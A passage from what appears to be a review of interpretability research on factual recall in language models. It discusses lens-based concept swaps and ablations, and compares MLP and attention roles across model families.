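The columns of $V$ are the directions for two tokens, $c$ holds the vector's coordinates along them, $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates, and $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Suppose a vector's coordinates are 5 for "France" and 1 for "China". They become 1 and 5 with $\alpha = 1$, and −3 and 9 with $\alpha = 2$. Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

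Barez and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens useful for intervention and the logit lens and tuned lens mainly useful for decoding. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on multi-step facts, ablating a concept along its Jacobian-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as using the direction from either of the other lenses. So if removing the logit lens's "hockey" direction left an answer unchanged, that would not show that the model does not use the concept. Even the Jacobian lens gives noisy directions, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that noise matters more for interventions than for readings. Ablating along a noisy direction may leave part of the concept in place, while steering along one also adds the error to the activations.

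#### Swapping countries and numbers

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap can change the answers to several questions. For countries, they used prompts about the capital, language and continent, among others. They swapped "France" and "China" at every token position, across a band of intermediate layers, and checked whether the model's top answer became the one for China. They did the same for months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question and 12 ordered pairs for each.

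The swaps redirected 42 of 48 answers for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total from 76 to 101 out of 192. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was weakly aligned with its lens direction before the intervention. The number swaps may have failed because the model calculates with small numbers outside the directions the lens can read, or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

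The country result is strong evidence that the model uses these directions, since a single change appropriately redirects questions about different attributes. But the swap exchanges the subjects themselves, so it shows that later computation depends on *which country* the prompt is about. It would work just as well if the vector at "France" contained no attributes and later layers looked up "Beijing" from "China". The swap also acts on every position, so the effect may not come from the subject token. The country names were single tokens too, so the experiment doesn't test how the model assembles a longer name.

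#### Swapping an intermediate step or an answer

A second set of swaps tests something closer to attributes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, random swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The readable word here is therefore one the model inferred from a description and then used to compute its answer.

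Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model has "spider" in usable form well before "8", which looks more like a sequential lookup than a vector that already holds every fact about spiders.

In a replication in Qwen 3.6 27B, by contrast, the review reports that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related in a simple linear way. If so, swapping "Paris" partly swaps "France" as well. Swapping attributes at a subject token will raise the same problem.

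#### Readable words that a task does not use

Gurnee and colleagues also show that a word the lens returns can matter for one task and not for another. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in various languages and, for instance, replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the positions of the question. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens returned the name of the language at similar rates in both tasks, so its presence in the list did not indicate whether the model would use it.

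Information can also be readable in early layers before the model uses it. Wei and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-3B questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and fitted a direction that distinguishes one requested country from another. This direction was readable at the end of the question in early layers, but changing it had a detectable effect on the answer only in later layers. Their related experiments with paired countries gave different results across models. In Gemma, the directions for the request and the answer had effects at partly overlapping depths, while in Llama the request direction had no sustained effect by the same criteria.

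For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at every position in a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step facts almost to zero. It hardly affected the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but it lowered the score on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

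These results do not settle whether ordinary recall needs readable attributes. Recognising a correct option may require less than producing a name, which would explain the difference between the two tests. The exception for likely outputs also leaves the answer itself intact at the last position, so a simple fact is more likely to survive. The experiment does cast doubt on the assumption that every answer about a subject passes through words near the top of a lens reading.

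#### An attribute swap at the subject token

Testing the enrichment account requires a narrower version of the swap. A researcher could exchange "hockey" and "football" only at the last token of "Mark Messier", and only in the layers before later positions read from it. If the model then completes "Mark Messier plays the sport of" with "football" but still completes "Mark Messier was born in" with "Canada", it uses the sport stored at his name. If the birthplace changes too, the swap has probably changed which person the model represents. Swapping two attributes irrelevant to the question, at the same strength, would control for general disruption.

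A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the lens might have a poor direction for "hockey" or the model might store a second copy of the sport outside that direction. Another direction to try is the average vector for football players minus the average for hockey players, which does not depend on any lens.

### Other model families

Choe and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing each of 17 models on 100 prompts it had answered correctly. Their restoration test, described earlier, pointed to early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models but to early attention in Qwen models. Two further tests complicate that contrast.

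The first experiment tests which sublayers the model needs to produce the answer from a restored subject. The researchers added noise to the subject's embeddings and then restored the clean vector at the last subject token, which brought back part of the answer's probability. They repeated this while holding one kind of sublayer at its noisy output in the layers where the earlier effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared.

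| Model | Attention held at its noisy output | MLP held at its noisy output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled onto Qwen, 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

MLPs matter most by this measure in every model, including the two based on Qwen. Because the test scores the answer instead of a word list, it supports the role of MLPs without relying on the lens.

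The second test is closer to Geva and colleagues' knockout. Choe and colleagues zeroed five consecutive attention or MLP sublayers at the last subject token and scored the top 50 tokens against words from Wikipedia. They used a separate language model to compare meanings and counted a token as a hit if it was close enough to any candidate word. With about a thousand candidates, near matches are easy to find, so their rates are not comparable with the original attributes rate. Removing early MLPs caused a large drop in the hit rate in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Removing early attention also caused a large drop in the Qwen-based models.

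Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many factual associations in early attention. They discount the answer-based test for attention because information can take other routes when one attention layer fails. All three results also fit a different explanation, in which early attention gathers the parts of the name at its last token and MLPs then turn the assembled name into facts. Restoring the attention output would restore the name, removing that output would deprive the MLPs of their input, and holding the MLPs at their noisy outputs would block the lookup. Qwen would then differ from other models in how much the answer depends on assembling the name, but not necessarily in where it stores facts. Choe and colleagues mention the way models split names into tokens as a possible cause of the difference.

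Results also vary within model families. Removing early attention caused the clearest drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Early attention also made a notable contribution in GPT-2 Large in the restoration test, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled onto Qwen gave inconsistent results. With 100 prompts per model, some of these differences may be noise. For non-transformer models such as Mamba, the evidence is about how information flows from the subject and does not identify a counterpart to the early MLPs.

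*Too Late to Recall* (2025) studied models that can receive a subject as text or as an image. In all the language models it tested, two sites mattered for recall: early layers at the subject's tokens, and middle to late layers at the last position. In LLaVA-style vision-language models, which build on such language models, the early site was inactive when the subject came from an image. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both sites were active even with images. Recall therefore commonly involves early processing at the subject, but some models use only the later site when the subject is an image.

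The researchers then copied early MLP outputs from the text-only models into the LLaVA models and measured how far factual recall recovered. A similar test could complement removal experiments within a single language model. One could copy the early MLP outputs from "Mark Messier" to an invented name with the same number of tokens, then ask which sport the invented person plays. If the model answers "hockey", the copied outputs contain enough information to produce the fact. That information could be the sport itself or only Messier's identity. To find out which, one could subtract what his outputs share with those of other hockey players before copying them. If the model then stops answering "hockey" but still names his teams, the shared part carried the sport.
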